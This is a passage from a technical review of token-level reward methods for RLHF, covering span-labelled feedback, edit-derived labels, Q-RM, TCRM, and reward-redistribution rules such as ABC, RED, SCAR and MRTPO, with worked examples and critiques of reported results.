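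Part of the gap on ProcessBench may instead be due to formatting, since its solutions are formatted differently from the training data, and Gao and colleagues cite earlier findings that implicit rewards generalise worse than ordinary reward models. The better token signal also helped in training, where policies trained using GRPO with IPVRM averaged 16.3% accuracy, against 14.0% with the DPO reward model. Because the log-ratio exists for every token in the vocabulary, they could also score likely tokens that the policy had not sampled, which raised the average to 16.7%.

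## How is a separate token-level reward model trained?

A separate reward model can score tokens without having to write good text. The architecture needs little change, because a transformer computes an internal state at every token, and the layer that turns the last state into a score can do the same for the others. But the individual token scores still lack training targets. Early methods had people or other language models point out the errors. Later ones infer token scores from preferences between whole responses, which developers usually have already.

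### Human labels on spans

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark the errors in T5-large's answers to factual questions. The model answered from passages supplied with each question. Annotators highlighted irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, and separately any claim that was false or that the passages didn't support. They also recorded whether the answer as a whole left out important information.

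Two annotators who labelled the same 300 examples rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed in 83% of cases on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, and in 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Even these detailed human labels were too imprecise to support a score for every token, so Wu and colleagues scored relevance for each part of a sentence, factual accuracy for each sentence and completeness once per answer.

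The error labels cost no more than ordinary preference labels. Annotators took about six minutes and earned about $1.65 either to mark the errors in one answer or to compare four answers to the same question. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model per error type. The relevance and accuracy models give +1 to a clean segment and −1 to a faulty one, and PPO receives that score, multiplied by a weight, at the segment's last token. The accuracy weight is 0.5, so a sentence containing a false claim gets −0.5. The completeness model learned from pairs of answers and ranked 70.9% of test pairs correctly. A reward model trained on overall preferences reached 57.2%, which suggests that overall preferences were harder to learn from.

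Annotators then compared the resulting policy with one trained on overall preferences, using 200 test questions. They judged its answer more complete in 39 cases and less complete in 19. They preferred its answer overall in 61 cases and the other policy's in 49, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The comparison also changes the labels, the number of reward models and the placement of the rewards all at once.

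A second experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of reward placement much better. The task was to continue web text without toxic language, and an existing toxicity detector supplied the reward. The response-level version gave a reward of 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. The sentence-level version rewarded each sentence by the drop in toxicity it caused, with a negative reward if toxicity rose. These rewards add up to the response-level reward minus a constant, so this is in effect potential-based shaping. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence-level rewards and to 0.130 with the response-level reward. Wu and colleagues tuned the two runs separately, which led to a weaker KL penalty for the sentence-level one. A weaker penalty could account for the lower toxicity, but it would also tend to make the text less fluent, and the sentence-level text was more fluent.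 The policy was GPT-2 large, its value function was a smaller model, and no text exceeded 48 tokens.

Rewarding each segment also affects answer length. Most of the policy's sentences pass the accuracy check, so an extra sentence usually earns a bonus, while the relevance model penalizes irrelevant sentences. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, removing the relevance model made answers about three quarters longer, as the policy copied from the passages, and removing the accuracy model made them about a quarter shorter. The paper lists among its limitations that someone has to define the error types and balance the reward models' weights for every new task.

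Later work lets annotators describe errors in their own words. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) matches each phrase of a written critique to the tokens it concerns and trains a reward model that produces a critique and scores for spans of text.

### Labels from edits

Another way to find the faulty tokens is to correct the response and see what changed. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had Claude-2 minimally edit the less preferred response in each pair of a preference dataset to improve it. The edited version became the chosen response and the original the rejected one.

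Their reward model scores every token, and a response's reward is the average of its token scores. If the two versions have equal length and the unchanged tokens keep their scores, those tokens cancel in the Bradley-Terry loss. What remains is

−log σ( (1/T₁) Σ r(changed tokens, edited) − (1/T₂) Σ r(changed tokens, original) )

where T₁ and T₂ are the two lengths. Suppose the editor replaces "Sydney" with "Canberra" in the five-token answer. The loss then depends only on the gap between the scores of those two words, divided by five. Ordinary preference pairs leave open which token deserves the credit, and a minimal edit largely settles it.

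Both assumptions are fragile. The end marker is the same token in both answers, but it follows different text, so a model could lower the full loss just as well by scoring it differently in each. Edits also change length. In the paper's example about the Earth's crust, the edit expands one sentence from 18 words to 27. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that the simplified loss assigns rewards correctly.

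The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and used Claude to compare its answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Ordinary PPO won 46.5% of comparisons. PPO with a response-level reward model trained on the edited pairs won 51.2%, and adding token-level rewards raised this to 51.6%. Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points. Nearly all of the 5.1-point improvement therefore came from the edited data, and the contribution of token-level rewards is indistinguishable from zero. Claude both edited the data and judged the answers, which may have inflated the data's effect. With the edited data and token-level rewards together, training reached its best performance in two hours instead of four, but this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

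In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used no reward model. Annotators mark the spans they like and dislike and explain why, and the model rewrites the disliked spans one at a time from left to right. The researchers then trained the policy directly on preference pairs, each made up of one version and the next. The resulting models beat those trained on ordinary comparisons or on complete rewrites.

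### Preferences between whole responses

If the only labels are preferences between whole responses, training the reward model requires a rule for combining its token scores into one score per response. The Bradley-Terry loss compares these combined scores, and its gradient reaches every token score through the rule. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied several such rules, with token scores between 0 and 1, and extended the loss from pairs to rankings of three or more responses.

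Summing the token scores implies that each token adds its own share of quality. When all scores are positive, every extra token raises the total, which favors longer responses. Averaging removes this advantage by treating quality as a rate, but it also dilutes errors, so one false word has a hundredth of the effect in a 500-word answer that it has in a five-word one. Taking the maximum means that one excellent token can make a response good, while taking the minimum means that one bad token can spoil it. Yang and colleagues used smooth versions of the maximum and minimum so that every token receives some gradient.

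The table applies the four rules to a response of five tokens and one of 15, where every token has a score of 1. The first two rows reproduce an example from the paper, and the others use its formulas and its setting of β = 2. C is the average length of the responses being compared, which is 10 here.

| Rule | Formula | 5 tokens | 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ r | 5 | 15 |
| Average | (C/T) Σ r | 10 | 10 |
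| Soft maximum | C β log Σ exp(r/β) | 42 | 64 |
| Soft minimum | −C β log Σ exp(−r/β) | −22 | −44 |

Yang and colleagues describe the soft minimum as unaffected by length, but by this arithmetic it favours short responses, just as the soft maximum favours long ones. Both rules also weight tokens quite evenly at β = 2. Under the soft maximum, the best possible token gets only 1.65 times the weight of the worst, so neither rule really tests the idea that a single token determines a response's score.

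In their experiments, the rules differed little. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, the average scored 38.17 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary. The soft minimum scored 38.01, the sum 37.93 and the soft maximum 37.26. Replacing the token scores with one score per summary lowered the mean of three ROUGE measures from 32.63 to 31.69. These experiments did not test reinforcement learning from human preferences. They used T5-small, an automatic metric replaced human preferences, and the token scores weighted the words of reference summaries in supervised training. By January 2025, Yang and colleagues considered single tokens too fine a unit and had moved to short segments of text.

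### Q-RM: token scores as advantages

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from preferences between responses, but derives its loss from reinforcement-learning theory. Its model, Q-RM, is meant to replace DPO's implicit reward. Chen, Yang and colleagues object that the implicit reward depends on the probability the trained model assigns to a token, and a poorly trained model can be confident and wrong. They also object that it depends on a reference model, which adds computation and can produce extreme values.

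The Q-RM paper compares its token rewards with DPO's implicit reward on a word problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The implicit reward gave high scores to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect solution, and placed little weight on the amounts that mattered, such as "$7", "$133" and the wrong answer "$135". Q-RM gave "$135" a low score and the correct "0.05" a high one. The DPO loss allows high scores for line breaks because it subtracts one response's total reward from the other's, so any amount added equally to both cancels out. Q-RM's loss compares averages and has nearly the same weakness, so the loss alone doesn't explain Q-RM's better scores in this example and the others in the paper's appendix.

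Q-RM's derivation begins with what Chen and colleagues call a discriminative policy. It takes the text so far, s, together with one candidate token, a, and returns a number Z(s, a), the logit. In principle, the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary define probabilities:

φ(s, a) = exp Z(s, a) / Σ exp Z(s, a′)

This policy only judges tokens and never writes text. Next comes a standard result for an agent that maximises reward plus β times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the options. The best such policy satisfies

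β log φ\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Here V\* is the best policy's value function, and Q\*(s, a) is the future reward that this policy can expect from choosing token a. Since Q\*(s, a) is the token's own reward plus the value of the next state s′, the reward must be

r(s, a) = β log φ\*(s, a) + V\*(s) − V\*(s′)

This is the relation behind DPO's implicit reward, but without the reference model. Along a response, all the value terms again cancel except V\*(s₀), the value of the prompt. Chen and colleagues then average the rewards over each response, so that length gives no advantage, and insert the averages into the Bradley-Terry model. V\*(s₀) would cancel from the comparison if the rewards were summed, but averaging divides it by a different length for each response, which leaves a remainder δ.

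The obstacle is the denominator of φ. The model would have to score every token in the vocabulary at every position. To avoid this, write z for the largest logit at a position and split the log-probability in two:

log φ(s, a) = ( Z(s, a) − z ) − log Σ exp( Z(s, a′) − z )

Chen and colleagues prove that the last term lies between zero and the policy's entropy at that position. They then assume that the best policy is almost certain of every token, so its entropy is close to zero and the term disappears. What remains of the largest logits, and of δ, goes into one constant γ. The training loss is

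−log σ( β( average Z of chosen − average Z of rejected ) − γ )

With the paper's settings of β = 0.2 and γ = 2, the predicted preference for the chosen response reaches 50% only when its average logit is at least 10 higher than the rejected response's.

To support the assumption of near-zero entropy, the paper reports an average of 0.078 for Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K solutions. A calculation often has only one sensible next token. The paper doesn't measure entropy on open-ended text such as letters or stories, where many tokens could sensibly come next. The assumption may also fail for rejected responses, which lead to positions that the best policy would seldom reach and where it may be less certain. The constant γ is also an approximation, because the quantity it replaces varies from pair to pair.

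Apart from γ, the result is essentially the loss on averaged token scores that Xu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues had already used. The loss contains only the logits of tokens that appear in the two responses, so training does not use the probabilities that gave the logits their meaning. The derivation matters more for how the scores are used afterwards. Chen and colleagues prove that, leaving β aside, an ideal logit minus the average logit at its position equals Q\* minus its own average, which is the token's advantage. A logit therefore already accounts for what follows the token, so adding later scores to it would count what follows twice.

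In PPO, the value function learns to predict the logit. Subtracting that prediction and the KL penalty from the logit gives the advantage, without generalised advantage estimation. Suppose Q-RM gives "Canberra" a logit of 1.0 and "Sydney" −1.5, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The value function should learn 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0, so without the penalty the advantages are 1.0 and −1.5. REINFORCE rescales all logits in the batch to mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies the gradient by the rescaled logit. Chen and colleagues caution that preferences determine only relative scores, while this procedure treats the scores as absolute.

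### What Q-RM gained

In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with reward models built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3-70B-Instruct. For mathematics, they sampled solutions from nine models and paired correct with incorrect ones, so the preference labels reflected whether a solution was correct. For general instructions, they used UltraFeedback. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K and the harder MATH, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, all in per cent.

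| Reward model | Mathematics, PPO | Mathematics, REINFORCE | AlpacaEval 2, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level | 46.74 | 48.58 | 24.33 | 26.53 |
| DPO implicit reward | 48.03 | 47.55 | 25.76 | 24.51 |
| Averaged token scores, after Yang and colleagues | 48.53 | 47.08 | 26.46 | 25.44 |
| Q-RM | 52.59 | 53.28 | 26.05 | 27.07 |

Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 45.33 in mathematics and 22.40 on AlpacaEval 2. In mathematics, PPO with Q-RM scored 5.85 points higher than PPO with the response-level reward model, 4.56 higher than with the implicit reward, and 4.06 higher than with averaged token scores, the method most similar to Q-RM.

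The response-level model may have been at an unfair disadvantage in PPO. Chen and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.9 instead of the usual 1, so a reward at the last token keeps only 0.5% of its value 50 tokens earlier. This setting doesn't affect Q-RM, which doesn't add up later rewards. The comparison with RLOO is more informative. RLOO used the same kind of response-level reward model, compared four responses to each prompt and scored 50.25. Q-RM scored 2.34 points higher with PPO and 3.03 points higher with REINFORCE. The claim that Q-RM needs about a twelfth as many samples as the response-level model on GSM8K is also based on the PPO comparison.

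The evidence for Q-RM is strong in mathematics but weaker on general instructions. There, Q-RM led the response-level model by 1.72 points with PPO and 0.54 with REINFORCE, and the averaged token scores did slightly better than Q-RM with PPO. Q-RM's lead in mathematics doesn't depend entirely on a reward model many times larger than the policy, since it held when both had 8 billion parameters. The researchers still recommend a large reward model, because scoring tokens is harder than scoring responses.

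Q-RM was the worst of the three models that Chen and colleagues tested at ranking whole responses. On held-out GSM8K pairs, the response-level model and the implicit reward both chose the correct solution more often than Q-RM did, yet the policies trained with them were worse. Ranking accuracy followed the same order in all four RewardBench categories. In the reasoning category, it was 87.21% for the response-level model, 84.67% for the implicit reward and 82.21% for Q-RM. Ranking tests only the average of Q-RM's token scores, whereas training uses each score separately. A developer who chose the reward model with the highest ranking accuracy would have trained a worse policy here, although the discount factor may account for part of the response-level model's poor result.

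### Training every token to predict the final score

More recent work makes the unused outputs of an ordinary reward model meaningful. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested how well reward models can pick the better of two responses from only the first half of each. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model was right 52.0% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 90.3% on complete responses.

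Nikulkov's method, TCRM, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss at the last token and adds two penalties. One is the squared difference between each token's output and the final score, and the other is the squared difference between neighbouring outputs. In both, the later output is a fixed target, so training adjusts only the earlier one. These are the usual losses for training a value function, and the reward model learns to predict the response's final score at every token. A token's credit is the change in that prediction, and the credits add up to the final score. When a list of Fibonacci numbers contained 10 instead of 8, the prediction dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed.

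With the penalties, the 8-billion-parameter TCRM reached 74.3% accuracy on half-finished responses and kept its accuracy on complete ones. A DPO model reached 77.8% on half-finished responses but ranked only 83.0% of complete pairs correctly. At 32 billion parameters, TCRM beat the DPO model on both complete and half-finished responses, scoring 88.9% against 78.3% on the half-finished ones. In PPO, one TCRM could serve as both reward model and value function, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%. The resulting policy matched one trained with an ordinary reward model.

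*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) avoids training a token-level model. Its method, P2T, extracts token credit from an existing process reward model, which is trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. P2T outperformed PRIME in mathematics and programming when both used the same starting model and training data. P2T still depends on labels for individual steps, which Chen and colleagues note take substantial human effort when a program can't generate them.

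## How can one score for a response be divided among its tokens?

Most developers of RLHF systems already have a reward model that scores whole responses. Redistribution divides that model's score among the tokens, without new labels or further reward-model training. The token rewards add up to the original score or differ from it only by a constant for each prompt. The best-known rules calculate each token's share from the reward model's attention weights, from changes in its score as the response grows, or from its scores when parts of the response are missing.

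A rule can be unsound even if its token rewards add up to the correct total. Potential-based shaping leaves every token's true advantage unchanged, but other rules may cause training to favour different tokens. A rule may also apply the reward model to text very different from the complete responses that the model was trained on.

### Attention weights

When a transformer computes a token's internal state, it takes a weighted average of information from the tokens up to that point. These attention weights are positive and sum to 1. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, read them as a measure of each token's importance. Since the reward model computes its score from the last token's state, they take that token's weights in the final layer, average them over the layer's parallel attention computations, and rescale them to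 sum to 1 over the response. In their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), token t receives

β αₜ R(x, y)

where αₜ is its weight and R(x, y) is the score of the whole response. The last token also receives the remaining (1 − β) R(x, y). With β = 1 and a score of +2, a weight of 0.6 on "Canberra" gives that word a reward of 1.2. The reward model computes the weights anyway, so the extra cost is close to zero, but the policy and the reward model must split text into the same tokens.

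Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary PPO and with a version that spreads the score evenly over the tokens. All three used the same total reward, KL target and PPO settings. The table shows the average learned reward during training.

| Task | Policy | Score at the end | Even split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Reddit summaries | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
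| Dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, ABC reached ordinary PPO's highest reward in fewer than half the steps. In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred ABC's responses to ordinary PPO's in 69% of comparisons. The even split alone produced 0.66 points of ABC's 0.77-point gain there, so most of the benefit came from giving the reward earlier and little from the attention weights. The pattern was similar on longer film reviews, where the even split and ABC both stayed stable while ordinary PPO became unstable as the required length grew to 140–160 tokens. This instability is consistent with the way generalised advantage estimation shrinks a late score, but Chan and colleagues did not search extensively for settings that would have stabilised ordinary PPO.

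Some evidence from agents suggests that attention adds information beyond a token's position. *AttnSR* (2026) uses attention to reward individual steps in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Its success rate was 97.1%, compared with 91.2% for PPO and 92.3% for a version whose step rewards depended only on position and increased over time. That version also lacked a confidence filter, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

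Because attention weights are positive, every token's share has the same sign as the total. If "The capital is Sydney" scores −2, ABC can penalise "The" less than "Sydney" but can't reward either token. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) has the same limitation within a sentence because it learns non-negative weights for the sentence's tokens.

ABC's theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it appears. In potential-based shaping, the potential may depend only on the text so far. Chan and colleagues present ABC as a case of this, but their potential is the final score times the attention share of the tokens so far, and both quantities depend on how the response ends. Every response still keeps its total reward, so the policy with the highest expected total does not change.

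However, PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onwards, not with the total. This is valid as long as earlier rewards can't depend on the token, but under ABC they can. Suppose the policy has written an opening and chooses between a continuation that brings the total reward to 2 and one that brings it to 1. If the opening gets 80% of the attention in the first finished response and 10% in the second, the rewards left for the two continuations are 0.4 and 0.9. PPO would then favour the worse continuation, even with a perfect value function.

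### Changes in the running score

*RED* avoids this problem. It applies the reward model's output layer to the internal state at every token, which gives a running score, and pays each token the change in that score:

rₜ = R(x, y₁…yₜ) − R(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

RED also adds very little computation, because one pass through the reward model supplies all the scores. The differences between consecutive scores sum to R(x, y) − R(x), where R(x) is the score of the prompt without a response. This total differs from the original score only by R(x), which depends only on the prompt.

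RED is strictly a form of potential-based shaping. Its potential is the running score for an unfinished response and zero for a finished one. The text so far and the chosen token determine the scores before and after that token, so the rewards fit the ordinary token-level formulation, although the paper calls them non-Markovian because they involve the previous step's score. In effect, RED gives PPO the running score as a first estimate of the value function.

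The main experiment used Nectar, a dataset of chat prompts whose responses GPT-4 had ranked. GPT-4 also compared each trained policy with the fine-tuned model it started from. Win and loss rates are percentages, and most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Starting model | Method | Learned reward | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | PPO | 1.46 | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | ABC | −0.43 | 28.5 | 31.5 |
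| LLaMA-7B | RED | 3.48 | 59.5 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | PPO | 3.97 | 38.0 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | ABC | 2.48 | 28.0 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | RED | 5.63 | 44.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 4.16 | 28.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RED | 4.50 | 33.5 | 28.5 |

RED raised the learned reward with all three models, but GPT-4's evaluations clearly improved only with the oldest, LLaMA-7B. With Llama 3, wins rose by 6.5 points and losses by 6.0, while with Qwen, wins rose by 5.0 points and losses by 6.5. On Reddit summaries, RED improved GPT-4's evaluations with LLaMA-7B and Qwen but not with Llama 3. On Nectar, RED also moved the policy further from the reference model, which could account for some of its higher reward.

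ABC did worse than ordinary PPO on Nectar with both models tested. The RED paper suggests that attention weights didn't reflect how much each token contributed to the score. RED still beat ordinary PPO after its developers added random noise as large as the normal variation among a response's token rewards and corrected the total at the last token. Random noise averages out over many responses, but a reward model that consistently scored certain openings too high or too low would distort the value function every time.

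The developers also asked 20 people to judge whether the rewards generally highlighted the important tokens in ten examples each. The participants found 97% of the examples reasonable. This was a lenient test because they did not label tokens themselves.

### Scores for unfinished text

RED works well only if the running score is informative, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses may assign arbitrary scores to partial ones, because the loss is computed only from scores for full responses. The proof shows only that this can happen, and measurements conflict on whether it usually does.

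*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between a reward model's score for the first 100 tokens and its score for the full response, but some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that, on 50 prompts, the correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. But *TreeBoN* (2024), which tracked a reward model's score sentence by sentence, calls partial scores "chaotic and not accurate". In Nikulkov's experiments, the ordinary reward model was barely better than chance at comparing half-finished responses.

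The results may differ because the comparisons differ. A correlation across many prompts can be high just because some prompts get higher scores than others regardless of the response. Nikulkov tested differences between responses to the same prompt, which are what a policy learns from.

Several methods therefore train the reward model on partial responses too. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* gives each partial response the label of the full response it came from. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trains for consistency between partial and full scores and gives less weight to short partial responses, where the reward model is less certain. Nikulkov's model, also trained to score partial text, penalised filler. When it scored "It is Rome" as an answer to "What is the capital of Italy?", the score fell over the first words and rose sharply at "Rome". Methods that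 need this training lose the main convenience of redistribution, which is that it works with any existing reward model.

ABC avoids the problem because it computes its weights on the complete response. RED scores unfinished text but keeps the words in order. The Shapley rule departs further from a complete response because it scores text with gaps in the middle.

### Shapley values

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. They cut the response into units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. One then imagines adding the units in every possible order and notes how much each one changes the score when it arrives. The average change is the unit's Shapley value. For N units, the value of unit i is

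φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of other units, |S| is the number of units in the set, and v(S) is the reward model's score when only those units are present. The units keep their original positions, and blanks fill the gaps. An empty response counts as zero, so the values add up to the full score. SCAR pays each unit's value at its last token.

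Suppose the answer "It is not / Sydney / but Canberra" is split into three phrases, and the prompt alone scores zero. The phrase "but Canberra" always adds 2 to the score. "Sydney" subtracts 2 unless "It is not" is also present, and "It is not" has no other effect. The full response therefore scores +2.

The score-difference rule adds the phrases in their written order. The running score is 0 after "It is not", still 0 after "Sydney" and 2 at the end. The Shapley rule averages each phrase's effect on the score over all six orders. In three of them, "Sydney" is added before "It is not", so "Sydney" lowers the score by 2 and "It is not" later raises it by 2. In the other three, neither phrase changes the score.

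| Rule | It is not | Sydney | but Canberra | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score differences | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Shapley values | +1 | −1 | +2 | +2 |

The Shapley rule gives "It is not" credit for preventing an error, which the running score misses. But it also penalises "Sydney" for harm that the word would do without the negation. A policy writes from left to right, so "Sydney" does no damage once "It is not" is in place, and zero is the better credit for choosing it. Shapley values are fair in the sense that units with equal contributions get equal credit, but dividing a finished response's score fairly is not the same as computing advantages.

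SCAR isn't potential-based shaping in the strict sense either. Cao and colleagues invoke the shaping theorem, but they prove only that the total reward of each response stays the same. Suppose the policy could also have answered "It is not / a secret: / Canberra". This answer also scores +2, but its Shapley values are 0, 0 and +2 because its phrases don't affect one another. The rewards from the second phrase onwards add up to +1 for the answer with "Sydney" and +2 for the one with "a secret". PPO would therefore favour "a secret", although the two answers are equally good. Under the score-difference rule, those rewards add up to +2 for both answers.

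Exact Shapley values also require a score for every combination of units, or about a million scores for 20 units. SCAR needs fewer scores because it uses larger units and an approximation called the Owen value. A grammatical parser first groups the units. To compute a unit's value, SCAR tries different combinations within that unit's group but includes or omits every other group as a whole. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of units. On Reddit summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with single tokens and 7 with phrases, and the two reached similar rewards in one run each.

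SCAR can also mix its dense reward with the original one by distributing a share α according to the Shapley values and giving the remaining 1 − α to the last token. Cao and colleagues set α to 0.8 for film reviews and instructions and to 1 for summaries. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) reports the final learned rewards on test prompts, averaged over five random seeds.

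| Task | Score at the end | Even split | ABC | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

SCAR had the highest reward on each task, although its lead on film reviews is uncertain because ABC's reward there had a standard deviation of 1.60. Language-model judges preferred SCAR's summaries to ordinary PPO's in 61.2% of comparisons and to ABC's in 60.3%. For instructions, the figures were 56.3% and 54.9%. Each percentage comes from about 1,000 comparisons, so these leads are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest compared with the near tripling of the learned reward on summaries.

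In Zhang's table, ABC and the even split both scored below ordinary PPO on instructions, whereas both had beaten it in Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment on the same preference dataset. The two results need not conflict, because Chan and colleagues averaged the reward over training, which favours methods that learn quickly, while Zhang's table gives results for the finished policies.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SCAR assumes the reward model can score partial text meaningfully. Ideally, they write, the policy would fill the gaps and v(S) would be the average score of the results. SCAR leaves the gaps blank instead, which takes less computation. Zhang criticises earlier methods for scoring partial responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, but the same criticism applies to a response full of blanks.

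Other methods divide the score in a similar way. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) estimates each token's contribution with two explanation methods, SHAP (which builds on Shapley values) and LIME, and tunes how these estimates enter the reward. *SSVPO* applies Shapley values to the steps of mathematical solutions.

### Several rewards at once

Many training runs combine several rewards, and each may concern different tokens. RED can divide separate scores for helpfulness and harmfulness among the tokens, then combine them at each token. With LLaMA-7B and PPO, the share of safe responses rose from 50.3% to 54.9%. With RLOO, helpfulness rose but the share of safe responses fell from 44.2% to 37.0%, so dividing each score did not by itself resolve the conflict between them.

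Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, study rewards that a program can compute, for example by checking whether a response follows each instruction in its prompt. They start from GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward separately within a group of responses and gives every token the sum. Suppose a user asks for Australia's capital and a particular closing phrase, and the policy answers "Canberra" but omits the phrase. GDPO applies the penalty for the missing phrase to every token in the response, including those in the correct answer.

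Zhai and colleagues' method, MRTPO, finds the relevant tokens by replaying the response. The policy computes its next-token probabilities at every position twice, once with all the information that the checks use and once without the information for one of them. For instructions, the second replay simply leaves one instruction out of the prompt. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of probabilities, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 here, gives the token's relevance q to that reward. The reward's advantage for the token is then multiplied by

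w = (1 − β) + β q / q̄

where q̄ is the average relevance over the response. The weights average 1, so the total credit matches GDPO's. At the paper's setting of β = 0.5, a token with three times the average relevance gets a weight of 2, and an irrelevant token gets 0.5. Finally, MRTPO adds up the weighted advantages of all the rewards for each token.

In MRTPO, the programs check only complete responses. MRTPO reweights advantages directly and can alter the balance of the update, so it isn't potential-based shaping. Any single reward gives all tokens the same sign, as in ABC, but the sum over several rewards can be positive for one token and negative for another.

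The replay often identified the relevant part of the response. When a response correctly ended with a required phrase, that phrase accounted for about 40% of the total distance but only 4% of the tokens. When a response violated an instruction, the distance shifted to where the missing text belonged, such as the first token when the opening quotation mark was absent.

The comparison with GDPO isolates the effect of credit placement well, because both methods compute the same advantage for each reward. Zhai and colleagues trained two models on prompts with 5 to 13 instructions each and tested them on IFBench, which uses types of instruction absent from training. The share of responses that followed every instruction was higher than with GDPO, rising from 36.4% to 38.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 35.7% to 38.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points. Each percentage is an average over five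 training runs, with standard deviations between 1.5 and 2.6 points, so both gains are a little over two standard errors. Averaged over all the instruction benchmarks, the gains were 1.2 and 0.7 points.

The IFBench result also depends on β. With Qwen2.5-7B, β values of 0.25 and 0.75 gave 35.8% and 36.1%, hardly better than uniform credit. Zhai and colleagues used 0.5 for every task instead of tuning β for each one, but the gain still calls for caution because it nearly disappears at the other two values.

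Translating questions into database queries gave a cleaner test of whether it matters which tokens get the credit. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 71.6% accuracy with GDPO and 73.2% with MRTPO. Shuffling the weights within each response lowered MRTPO's accuracy to 71.0%, so the benefit came from putting credit on the right tokens. Using one shared set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.6%, which suggests that much of the gain doesn't require separate weights for each reward.

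When models were trained to call software tools, a task with only two rewards, MRTPO's main advantage was faster learning. After ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with MRTPO used the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% under GDPO. The two methods reached similar final accuracy. MRTPO's replays made each training step take 10–20% longer.

All of this evidence comes from automatic checks, not human preferences. MRTPO needs a written description of what each reward checks, and that description must change the policy's predictions at particular tokens. A reward for response length isn't tied to particular tokens, so Zhai and colleagues recommend dividing its credit evenly among all of them. They have not yet tested rewards that depend on a language model's judgement.

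## Can preferences be applied token by token without reinforcement learning?

DPO trains on recorded pairs of responses and needs no new samples from the policy, so it is simpler to run than PPO or RTO. Several methods keep that simplicity but change how individual tokens enter the loss. Their developers report gains over DPO, but the derivations rely on approximations. Other groups have rerun TDPO more often than the other methods, and they have found no consistent advantage over DPO.

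### Why unequal weights complicate DPO

DPO computes its loss from token probabilities, but every token has the same influence on it. Let u be the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. A gradient step pushes up the log-probability of every chosen token and pushes down that of every rejected token, all with the same strength, βσ(−u). If the responses are "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney", the pushes on the three shared words cancel. But if the rejected response is "It is Sydney", the words "It" and "is" are pushed down as strongly as the wrong city. *GAW-PO* (2026) therefore gives each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for tokens whose suppression would also harm good responses.

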